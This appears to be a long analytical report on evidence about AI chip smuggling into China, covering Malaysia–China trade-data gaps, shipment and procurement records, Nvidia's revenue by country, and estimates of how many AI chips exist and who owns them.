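More detailed records could distinguish between these explanations, because each leads to a different pattern. The prices below are based on the same chip prices and 38% server markup as before.

| Explanation | Likely value per machine | Timing | Where the missing exports would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100 or B200 servers | $309,000 to $552,000, or more at resale prices | Continues after April 2025 | In no record, or under a false code |
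| Lawful H20 servers | About $130,000 | Mostly February 2024 to April 2025 | In Malaysia's exports to Singapore or Hong Kong |
| Ordinary servers | Usually far below $100,000 | Follows factory output | In Malaysia's exports to Singapore or Hong Kong |
| Disagreement about codes | Any | Throughout | In Malaysia's exports to China, under other computer codes |

The value per machine would quickly show whether these were AI servers, but it is less useful for telling smuggled servers from H20 servers. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an American indictment in which prosecutors allege that 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. That is about $280,000 each, close to the price of an H100 server. But 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026 were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or roughly $180,000 each,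 according to Lowyat.NET's *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA*. Some smuggled machines may therefore look only a little more expensive than lawful H20 servers.

Knowing when the gap arose would help more. Lawful H20 sales stopped in April 2025, so they can't explain the gap if most of it dates from after that. If the gap widened again after Malaysia introduced permits in July, that would suggest exporters were hiding shipments from Malaysian customs. A large gap before the American controls of October 2022 would instead suggest that the two countries recorded product codes or country of origin differently.

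It would also help to add Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong, under all the computer codes, to see whether the missing servers appear there. This check is weaker because those exports also include servers that stayed in Singapore or went on to other countries. But if even this wider total fell well short of China's imports, lawful trade through Singapore and Hong Kong would no longer be a good explanation.

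Finally, ordinary goods that Malaysia sells to China, such as printers or keyboards, could serve as a comparison, as toys did in the antiquities study. If China also records six times as many of those as Malaysia does, the problem lies in the records. China's server trade with other countries could be checked in a similar way. Gaps with every partner would suggest a general fault in the data, whereas smuggling should produce gaps mainly for servers and mainly with countries on known smuggling routes.

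### What "consistent with" means here

Juniewicz describes the figures as "consistent with" smuggling, meaning that smuggling through Malaysia could produce such a gap. The gap is evidence of smuggling only to the extent that it would be less likely without smuggling, and the lawful trade in Malaysian-made servers makes that hard to judge.

Other evidence does show that the route exists. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that it had traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte had lawfully shipped the rack there as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). It traced the rack by serial numbers, so its finding doesn't depend on how anyone filled in a customs form. The finding makes it more reasonable to attribute some of the gap to smuggling,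 but one rack doesn't show how much.

Converting the gap to computing power adds further uncertainty. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled servers at the manufacturer's price, it would represent about 83,000 H100e in H100 servers, or up to 176,000 H100e in B200 servers. That would be 13% to 27% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If the Chinese importers declared resale prices at twice the manufacturer's price, the computing power would be half as much. It would be lower still if part of the gap was lawful trade.

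### Smuggling that leaves no gap

A small gap would not have ruled out smuggling through Malaysia either. If the exporter declares servers as "computer components" and the importer repeats that description and value, the two records match, but under the wrong code. Malaysian customs found the "computer components" label on the 72 servers from June, and Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that 30 servers seized in October travelled as "electric components". Copying a false description onto the import form would be easy for a careful smuggler, although it would expose the Chinese buyer to more risk in China.

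Diverted servers would also leave no gap if they were declared truthfully on both sides. Before July 2025, an exporter willing to break American law could have told Malaysian customs that the servers were going to China. The $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded may therefore include some diverted servers, which the method counts as ordinary trade. Servers that cross both borders undeclared add nothing to the gap either.

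Sending servers through other places can move the gap elsewhere or remove it. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China in 2023–25. If a server travels openly from Malaysia to Hong Kong and then enters mainland China undeclared, Malaysian and Hong Kong records can match while China has no record of the import. If the server was made in Taiwan and the Chinese importer declares it truthfully, any gap would instead appear in China's trade with Taiwan, which is so large that a few billion dollars would be much harder to notice.

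## What records of single shipments and purchases show

Trade statistics leave out the details that could identify an AI chip, but commercial databases contain some of the original records. These give the sender, the receiver and a description of the goods, which occasionally includes a chip model such as "A100" or "H100". Investigators have used these records to follow shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They have also found restricted chips listed in the purchase notices that Chinese universities and government bodies publish.

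### Where shipment records come from

An international shipment normally produces a manifest and a customs declaration. The airline or shipping line gives customs the manifest, which lists every consignment on board with its sender, receiver and a short description. The declaration adds the HS code and the value. Some governments publish these papers or release them on request. Vendors such as ImportGenius, Descartes Datamyne and Panjiva collect them, clean up the company names and charge for searches. Investigators used such databases well before the chip controls. *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* compares four of them and describes groups that used them to find weapons-related transfers and sanctions breaches.

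The fields in a record vary by country, according to Bellingcat's *ImportGenius*, a guide for investigators. An Indian record from ImportGenius can include the declaration number, the importer's ID, the quantity, the unit price and the customs agent. American records come from ships' manifests and usually give no price. Some countries release no HS codes, so ImportGenius uses AI to assign them, according to its *2025 in review* (2025). A search by code may therefore rely on the vendor's guesses. Searching the descriptions for model names avoids that problem but finds only shipments whose senders wrote the model down.

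The United States releases shipment records only for sea freight. This is a serious gap for tracking AI servers, which are valuable enough for their weight to travel by air. A bill in Congress, the Manifest Modernization Act of 2025, would add air, rail and road freight, but it had not come to a vote by December 2025.

### Which countries' records are for sale

Coverage is patchy in Asia, the region that matters most for AI chips. The table shows which countries there three large vendors list as sources of records with company names.

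| Country | ImportGenius | Descartes Datamyne | S&P Global's Panjiva |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Added in 2025 | Not listed | Yes |
| China | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Singapore | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Taiwan | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Vendors' descriptions of their coverage, including Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage* and S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva*, differ on China and Indonesia. ImportGenius describes Chinese records as closed to the public, so Panjiva may be selling older or less detailed ones. A vendor may also have only a short run of data for a country it lists. When ImportGenius (2025) launched its Vietnamese records in July 2025, they covered January 2024 to March 2025.

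A shipment between two countries can be found if either country's records are open, because those records include the foreign company at the other end. A server going from Taiwan to Vietnam appears in Vietnam's import records, and one going from Vietnam to Hong Kong appears in its export records. Vendors sell this as "mirror data" for countries that keep their own records closed. Trade Data Pro's *How can I obtain trade data for countries like China, Indonesia, Malaysia* recommends it for those three and for Singapore. Mirror data doesn't help when both countries' records are closed, as with a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China. So the $1,874 million of computer systems that Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in March 2025 can't easily be broken down by buyer.

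"Closed" records are ones the government doesn't release, but some get out anyway. The Thai outlet Thairath recounts that journalists used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to put the imports of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at $4.6 billion or more. Outsiders will find such records harder to check because there is no official source to go back to.

### Fifty shipments to Hong Kong and China

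*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), published in September, traced the 50 shipments by combining Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company data. It counted a chip only if a document mentioned it explicitly. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is somewhat less than the price of one server with eight H100s. The total would have bought about 480 H100s at $28,000 each, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

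Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International, dominated imports. Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that day's trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up about two-thirds of the total, and the other shipments, in which C4ADS sees a "consistent pattern," are worth less than $5 million.

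The records list A100, "H100/GH100" and "AD102-series" chips. The last two labels are ambiguous. GH100 is a die that Nvidia used in both the H100 and the H20, and AD102 is the die in both the RTX 4090 gaming card and weaker cards that Nvidia made for China. The die's name alone doesn't show whether a product needed an American licence. This could matter for the March shipments, which Tom's Hardware suggests were the trader's attempt to get ahead of the April 2025 controls. Those controls applied to the H20, which could still lawfully go to China in March.

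Some of the high-value shipments had round import values and no figures for cost, insurance, freight or weight. A round value is a reasonable warning sign, since a price converted from another currency rarely ends in several zeros, but it could also be a contract price in the original currency. Blank fields are weaker evidence, because countries differ in what they record and vendors may lose fields when they merge datasets. They would be stronger evidence if ordinary electronics shipments from the same country and month had those fields filled in.

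Shipments through Vietnam are particularly hard to interpret because the country has plants that test chips. An AI chip may make several trips for testing before it reaches a customer, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam can be routine. A later shipment from Vietnam to Hong Kong is harder to explain as part of testing, because a tested chip would normally go back to its owner or on to a server maker, and US rules treat Hong Kong like mainland China. Still, a shipment's timing and volume may not reveal its purpose, and a record of an A100 leaving Vietnam doesn't show whether it is the one that arrived from Taiwan.

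In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, in 2024, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also sent "similar server hardware" to a recipient in Beijing. The similarity makes diversion plausible, but here too only serial numbers could show that the servers were the same, and ordinary shipment records rarely include them.

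### The INPACT shipments

AEOW/INPACT, a group of open-source investigators, reported in 2025 on six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. The amounts are tiny, but the report describes individual shipments in enough detail to show how much an investigator can learn from them.

Etron Vietnam sent 8 A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 more in October. Company registers and a press article led the investigators to Suzhou Etron, a Shanghai-listed electronics manufacturer that apparently owns ELB and shares a website with Etron Vietnam. The chips therefore seem to have moved within one corporate group. ELB is also one of the two importers that C4ADS found. The two investigations may well rely on the same Vietnamese records, in which case neither independently confirms the other and their totals can't be added together.

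The shipments through Malaysia were harder to trace. A logistics firm, United Despatch Agent, sent two consignments to Chengdu Huo Feng Technology in February and March 2025. Freight forwarders often appear as the sender in place of the supplier, and AEOW/INPACT could not identify the supplier here. It could trace the buyer only to an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. Its suggestion that the chips could have benefited a Huawei computing centre in the city is little more than a guess based on that address.

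One of the two consignments was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming line and the H100 is a data-centre chip. AEOW/INPACT suspects deliberate disguise, but a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely, since someone trying to hide an H100 would more naturally leave "H100" off the label. If the label was a mistake, it doesn't establish what was in the box.

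### Servers from India to Russia

Shipment records can reveal much larger flows when the sender has little to hide. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drugmaker in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August that year. Two Russian trading companies imported the servers, which were worth $300 million. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024) reproduces part of the report, which drew on data from ImportGenius and NBD, another tracking firm.

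The model, Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, can contain Nvidia or AMD processors, so the name alone didn't identify the chips. But for 998 of the servers, the specifications in the records listed H100s. At eight chips per server, that is almost 8,000 H100s. The average value of $270,000 per server is close to what such a machine would cost, which makes it less likely that the descriptions were wrong.

Hindustan Times' *Amid western sanctions on Moscow, Indian firm exported Nvidia AI chips* points out that these exports were legal in India, which has not joined the Western sanctions. It also reports that the servers came from Malaysia and only passed through India. The exporter could describe the machines accurately without admitting an offence under Indian law, and the commercial databases cover both India and Russia. As a result, trade records showed a single case worth 22 times as much as the 50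 shipments in *Covert Compute*.

### What Chinese institutions announce that they are buying

Public institutions in China publish tenders, which invite suppliers to bid, and award notices, which give the winner and often the price. Many name Nvidia chips openly, because buying them is not a crime in China. These documents also identify the user of the chips, which customs papers often don't.

C4ADS reviewed notices from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026 and reports in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The chips were often a few items in a large order for many products. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the sales. One buyer, the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology,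 ordered four A100s.

Some of the published examples are weaker evidence. Shanghai Maritime University's two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards appear in a tender it had not yet awarded. If the count of 56 includes them, about a fifth of those chips had not yet been bought. The Peking University example lists networking equipment, Dell storage and a Huawei server, but no Nvidia processor.

Other reviews have covered more notices:

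| Review | Records | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS with the New York Times, 2024 | Over 100,000 procurement documents | 12 state-linked buyers of restricted chips |
| Reuters, April 2024 | Hundreds of tenders | 10 buyers of servers with restricted chips, from 11 little-known sellers |
| WireScreen, June 2026 | About 3,800 | About 500 attempts by military units to buy Nvidia products, 2019–2025 |
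| Reuters, November 2026 | 26 procurement and corporate records | Purchases and rentals of restricted chips by universities and institutes |

Many such finds may be of stock that predates the relevant export controls, as the 2024 Reuters review illustrates. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports that the deals were fulfilled between November 2023 and February 2024, just after Washington tightened its rules. Reuters couldn't tell whether the sellers had used stock from before the change, and Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available until then. This explanation has become less likely for A100s, which have been controlled since October 2022, though second-hand ones still circulate. It doesn't apply to Blackwell chips, which could never be lawfully shipped to China without a licence.

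WireScreen, a business intelligence firm, studied procurement by the Chinese military. Costello's summary of the study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), describes a network of 374 companies. It notes that American chips often appeared in the records inside "domestic" Chinese servers, where a search for "Nvidia" would miss them unless the procurement notice also listed the components. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* gives a figure of 500 procurement attempts. These were not necessarily all breaches, since the period starts three years before the chip controls and some attempts may have failed. Many of the records involve a single server with eight chips, or rented computing power.

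The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) started with the Chinese companies in Nvidia's partner directory and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked buyers, most of them on the Entity List. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and Nvidia says joining its partner network doesn't mean a company receives products from it.

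In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). By then the US government was considering licences for H200 sales to China, but it normally refused them for buyers on the Entity List. According to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*, the purchase notice doesn't establish how the supplier got the chips or whether anyone broke American law.

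The same university signed five contracts this year to rent computing power on H200s and other Nvidia chips from Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. Contracts like these show rentals that customs records miss, but they may not include the servers' location. Adding rented chips to purchased ones could also count the same chips twice if the rental company had smuggled them in.

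### How much a single record proves

A tender shows that an institution wanted a product. An award notice shows that it chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered. An export record shows that someone declared goods of a certain description to customs, on a certain date, for a certain receiver. None of these records proves that the goods matched their description or that the receiver kept them. Nor do they prove that the sale broke American law, since that depends on the chip model, the date, the parties and any licence.

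A Vietnamese export record, a matching Hong Kong import record and a notice from a Chinese buyer would together make a strong case if they all gave the same serial number. Serial numbers appear in some other Chinese filings. In November 2026 Bloomberg found one in a lender's papers, which showed that a Shanghai company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had made the rack. It is very likely the same rack that Gigabyte then traced to a customer in Malaysia.

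### Why the finds total millions and not billions

*Covert Compute* found about $15 million in shipments and purchases combined, and C4ADS considers it almost certain that these findings understate the true volume. US prosecutors and journalists allege diversion on a far larger scale. Epoch AI lists cases covering the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s, including one worth $2.5 billion.

Part of the contrast arises because the figures measure different things. The $4.6 billion that some headlines take from *Covert Compute* is the value of everything Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia, and much of that hardware may have stayed there. Shipment records show billions of dollars in such cases because the trade was conducted openly. They also show that Aivres, the Silicon Valley server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026.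 About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, but IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* stresses that the records do not establish any illegal transfer to China.

The gaps in coverage probably matter a great deal. Every large vendor sells records from Vietnam and India, two of the three countries in the C4ADS study, so their prominence may reflect open records more than heavy smuggling. Air freight from the United States is missing altogether. The Wire China recounts how a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024, and a courier flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. The consignment was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS study combined, but no part of its route appears in the records that the American, Singaporean or Hong Kong governments release to the main databases.

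Even when a shipment record is available, its description may be too vague to identify the chips. Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, has advertised servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Russian customers. Records from 52WMB, another trade database, show that it shipped servers and semiconductors to Russia over three years, but they don't identify who made the processors. WireScreen so couldn't confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. A search for model names would also have missed the servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026, which were shipped under similarly vague labels.

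Searching for model names therefore mainly finds senders who were careless or saw no risk in being accurate. Smugglers with more to lose have more reason to write something vague. Small smugglers can avoid the databases entirely. Shilov's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* retells a Wall Street Journal account of a student who carried six Nvidia cards from Singapore to China in his luggage and declared them at $100 each.

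Procurement notices have a similar bias towards small buyers. Universities and state institutes publish their purchases, while private AI companies, which need thousands of chips at a time, generally don't. C4ADS found 56 chips over six and a half months, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025. Estimating the total from procurement notices would require knowing what share of smuggled chips goes to institutions that publish such notices, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

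## What company accounts and component supplies show

Nvidia's accounts cover every chip it sells, whereas shipment records and tenders show only a few at a time. As a listed American company, Nvidia has to publish its revenue each quarter, and it breaks that revenue down by country. It assigns each sale to a country based on facts about the customer, and in 2025 it changed which fact it uses, so the country listed may not be where the chips went.

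### Nvidia's revenue by country

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) is its annual report for fiscal 2026, which ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026. Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it billed the customer until the quarter from August to October 2025, when it switched to the country where the customer has its headquarters. In *Segment Information*, a note to the accounts, Nvidia calls the new method "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue".

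Nvidia also recalculated earlier years, so figures for fiscal 2025 exist under both rules. The billing figures below come from *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page on the financial data site Bullfincher, and the rest come from Nvidia's own reports.

| Revenue, $ billion | Fiscal 2025, by billing | Fiscal 2025, by headquarters | Fiscal 2026, by headquarters | Quarter to July 26, 2026, by headquarters |
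|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 (47%) | 77.5 (59%) | 149.6 (69%) | 60.1 (62%) |
| Taiwan | 20.6 (16%) | 23.6 (18%) | 42.3 (20%) | 27.0 (28%) |
| China and Hong Kong | 17.1 (13%) | 25.0 (19%) | 19.7 (9%) | 7.9 (8%) |
| Singapore | 23.7 (18%) | In "other" | In "other" | In "other" |
| Other | 7.9 (6%) | 4.4 (3%) | 4.3 (2%) | 1.3 (1%) |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 96.2 |

The first two columns describe the same sales. The new rule moved $27 billion from Singapore and the smaller markets to the United States, China and Taiwan, so comparing an old figure with a new one gives the wrong trend. Revenue from China fell by 21% between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 when both years are counted by headquarters, but it appears to rise by 15% if the fiscal 2025 figure is counted by billing instead.

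### The Singapore puzzle

Under the old rule, Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market, with almost $24 billion of revenue in fiscal 2025. That would buy far more chips than a city-state of six million people could plausibly install, and in early 2025 many commentators suspected that the chips were going on to China.

Most of the goods that Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025, worth at least $21 billion, went somewhere else. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, which is the limit used for the $21 billion estimate. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, gave a lower limit in February 2025, when he told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore were less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. He described central billing as common practice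 among global companies.

This explains why the Singapore figure is so large, but not where the $21 billion of goods went. Neither Nvidia nor the minister published a breakdown by destination. Most of the buyers were probably large companies with a purchasing office in Singapore, but a firm that meant to divert servers could use a Singapore address too. Singapore has since prosecuted people over particular server deals. Neither the billing figure nor the low delivery figure is therefore good evidence of whether smuggling took place.

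### One sale, four countries

Suppose an American cloud company needs servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Its purchasing office in Singapore pays Nvidia's bill, and a contractor assembles the servers in Mexico. Each record of the sale then points to a different country:

| Record | Country shown | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's accounts, old rule | Singapore | Where Nvidia billed the customer |
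| Nvidia's accounts, new rule | United States | Where the buyer has its headquarters |
| Malaysian import statistics, by country of origin | Mexico | Where the servers were assembled |
| A count of chips by location | Malaysia | Where the servers run |

Under the new rule, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. If a Taiwanese server maker buys the chips and sells finished servers to a cloud company, the revenue appears under Taiwan rather than the cloud company's home country.

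This probably explains much of Taiwan's large share. Nvidia estimates that in fiscal 2026, 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. So at most about $10 billion of the Taiwanese figure was data-centre revenue for end customers elsewhere, including Taiwan. Nvidia gives no separate figures for the United States and Europe, and an end customer based in the United States may still put the servers in Malaysia.

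Taiwan's share can also change abruptly. Revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12 billion in the quarter to April 2026 to $27 billion in the next one, while revenue from American customers fell slightly. The increase is more likely to reflect some large buyers starting to order through Taiwanese manufacturers, or those manufacturers building more of the servers, than $15 billion of extra data centres in Taiwan. Nvidia reports that a single direct customer brought in 16% of its revenue in the later quarter, or about $15 billion, so one company's purchasing decisions can visibly change the whole table.

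### What the China figure contains

Nvidia's China figure covers all its products, including gaming cards and laptop chips, so it does not measure AI chips alone. It is still large enough to show that some of the spending was on AI hardware. In fiscal 2026, customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong spent $19.7 billion. Known sales of the H20, nearly all made before the April 2025 licence requirement, account for less than $5 billion of this, leaving about $15 billion. If none of the remainder was spent on data-centre products, these customers would have had to buy two-thirds of everything else Nvidia sold worldwide that year, which totalled $22 billion.

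Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers could all have come from products outside its data-centre business, since Chinese firms make many of the world's laptops and graphics cards, but this seems unlikely. It is impossible for the quarter to July 2026, when Chinese customers brought in $7.9 billion, more than the $7.2 billion Nvidia earned worldwide outside data centres.

The data-centre products in these figures did not necessarily go to China. Lenovo has its registered headquarters in Hong Kong and sells servers worldwide, so Nvidia may well count Lenovo's purchases as Chinese revenue, though it doesn't say which country it assigns each customer to. Some of the revenue may also have come from networking equipment, weaker chips that need no licence, or products sold under licence.

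For the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, then announced that shipments had stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Even this figure doesn't show how many chips reached the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter. At about $25,600 each, the average Hopper price that Epoch AI assumes for 2025, those chips would cost over $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only about 94,000. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong were not part of that quarter's licensed sales, or the reported number is too high.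 Nvidia's regional table doesn't resolve this because it counts Hong Kong and the mainland together.

### Turning revenue into a count of chips

Nvidia's accounts are much better evidence of how many chips exist than of where they are. To estimate the number for its AI Chip Sales database, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services (You et al.). It then divides the rest among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

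In the quarter from February to April 2025, for example, H20s brought in $4.6 billion, about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue, so the total was roughly $35 billion. Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of it. The table counts the rest as H100s and H200s, uses the midpoints of Epoch's price ranges and does not account for software.

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
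| H100 and H200 | $6.0 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $37,000 | 660,000 | 1,650,000 |
| Total | $35.1 billion | | 1,290,000 | 1,940,000 |

H20s were almost a third of the chips sold in that quarter but only 3% of the computing power. Estimates of computing power therefore depend heavily on each model's share of sales, which Nvidia mentions only in passing. The table uses single values for prices and shares, whereas Epoch draws them at random from plausible ranges many times and reports the median result with a 90% range.

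Prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. Revenue from those servers includes other components, so dividing it by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of chips. You et al. widen their price ranges to allow for this, though they think the effect is small because other companies assemble most servers.

### How accurate the count is

Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch's model. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and, once his count of dies is converted to packages, 3 million Blackwells, both excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Because the first estimate is too high and the second too low, the errors partly cancel out in total computing power. Huang's numbers imply about 11.5 million H100 equivalents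 and Epoch's about 10.7 million.

The close match on Hopper chips is weaker evidence than it appears, because it partly results from fitting the model to Nvidia's disclosure. When Epoch's researchers fixed an error in their code, the corrected model estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly. The revenue figures also differ. Huang put Hopper sales at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch's breakdown of the accounts gives about $126 billion. Rounding could explain some of the gap, and revenue from servers or lesser chips could explain more.

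Epoch AI says that most of its 90% ranges are within a factor of about 1.5 of the median. An estimate of 1 million chips of one type in one quarter would typically have a range of 670,000 to 1.5 million. Adding up many quarters reduces the percentage error if the mistakes are unrelated, but doesn't correct a mistake that affects every quarter, such as price estimates that are consistently too high.

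ChinaTalk's world total of about 20 million H100e, taken from Epoch, comes largely from this kind of calculation and goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* give data-centre revenue of $75 billion and $89 billion for the first two quarters of fiscal 2027. Nvidia then reported $107.6 billion for the third, bringing the three quarters' revenue to $272 billion between late January and late October 2026.

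Estimating chip numbers from Nvidia's data-centre revenue has become harder, because its quarterly reports now divide that revenue by type of customer instead of into computing and networking. If computing still makes up 84%, as in fiscal 2026, it brought in about $228 billion in nine months. Epoch's price ranges for the two main Blackwell models imply roughly $13,000 to $20,000 per H100 equivalent (H100e). Nvidia alone would then have sold between 12 and 17 million H100e in that period, well over half of the earlier world total. Sales of its newer Rubin chips would probably raise this estimate, since new generations have tended to offer more computing power per dollar.

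### Chips that companies make for themselves

This method relies on sellers reporting what they earn from AI chips. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so their accounts show no comparable sale to the final owner. AMD sells its chips but reports the revenue together with that from ordinary server processors, so Epoch has to estimate the split from occasional remarks by executives.

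Broadcom's revenue can be used to estimate how many TPUs Google buys, because Google buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives have said that custom processors make up around 65% of it, or $13 billion. You et al. attribute roughly $12 billion of this to Google. To get a number of chips, they divide revenue by a price estimated from the cost of each chip's parts and Broadcom's profit margin, which they put between 50% and 65%. A TPU that cost $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one, so for the same revenue the lower margin gives a count more than 40% higher.

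The mix of models matters even more for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 Epoch changed its assumptions about when each TPU generation had entered production and about Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated total computing power rose by 36%, because the new estimate included more of the stronger models.

Amazon's chips are harder still to count. Amazon owns the firm that designs its Trainium chips and drives down what outside partners earn, so no supplier's revenue gives a clear total. Epoch instead starts from two data centre sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that these sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. Epoch judges from the growth in Amazon's rental revenue and from analysts' comments that this was about half of all Trainium2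 chips, which puts the total at 2 to 3 million. The 1.3 million is a solid lower limit because the buildings exist, but the total depends heavily on the guess that they held half the chips.

This evidence locates chips more precisely than Nvidia's accounts do. The estimate for about half of Amazon's chips starts from a known building, while Nvidia's accounts give only the location of the buyer's headquarters.

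In-house chips also distort any estimate based on dollar values. You et al. cite a cost to Amazon of around $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power. That works out to $6,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e). The newest TPU in their data costs Google about $5,200 per H100e. Both figures are less than half the Blackwell price per H100e, so $1 billion of TPUs in customs records would represent far more computing power than $1 billion of Blackwells.

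### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's second database, AI Chip Owners, divides the totals from AI Chip Sales among companies. It relies on vendors' statements about their customers, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. For some owners, it instead uses the capacity of their data centres, such as the Colossus site of Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that some of the shares are very uncertain, including most of the large cloud companies' shares of Nvidia chips before 2024.

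A significant minority of chips goes into an "Other" category, which includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national AI projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own servers. This makes it harder to tell which countries the chips go to, because many of the buyers outside the United States and China are in this group. Nvidia's projects with foreign governments alone made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025.

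The database's China category contains Huawei's chips, Nvidia and AMD chips that were approved for export, and chips sold in 2022 before the first controls. Smuggled chips are in a separate category that users have to switch on, so two people can quote different totals for China from the same database. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are in neither category.

Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. Chinese-owned chips are therefore a fair stand-in for lawful chips in the country. The same reasoning doesn't work for American companies, which commonly build data centres abroad.

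### China's own chips

Import statistics don't include the chips that Huawei makes and sells within China. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so the available figures come from analysts, journalists and officials.

Huawei's main models in recent years have been the Ascend 910B, which has one processor die, and the 910C, which has two. Estimates for 2025 differ widely. The last column converts each estimate to H100e using the ratios implied by Epoch's figures, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

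| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
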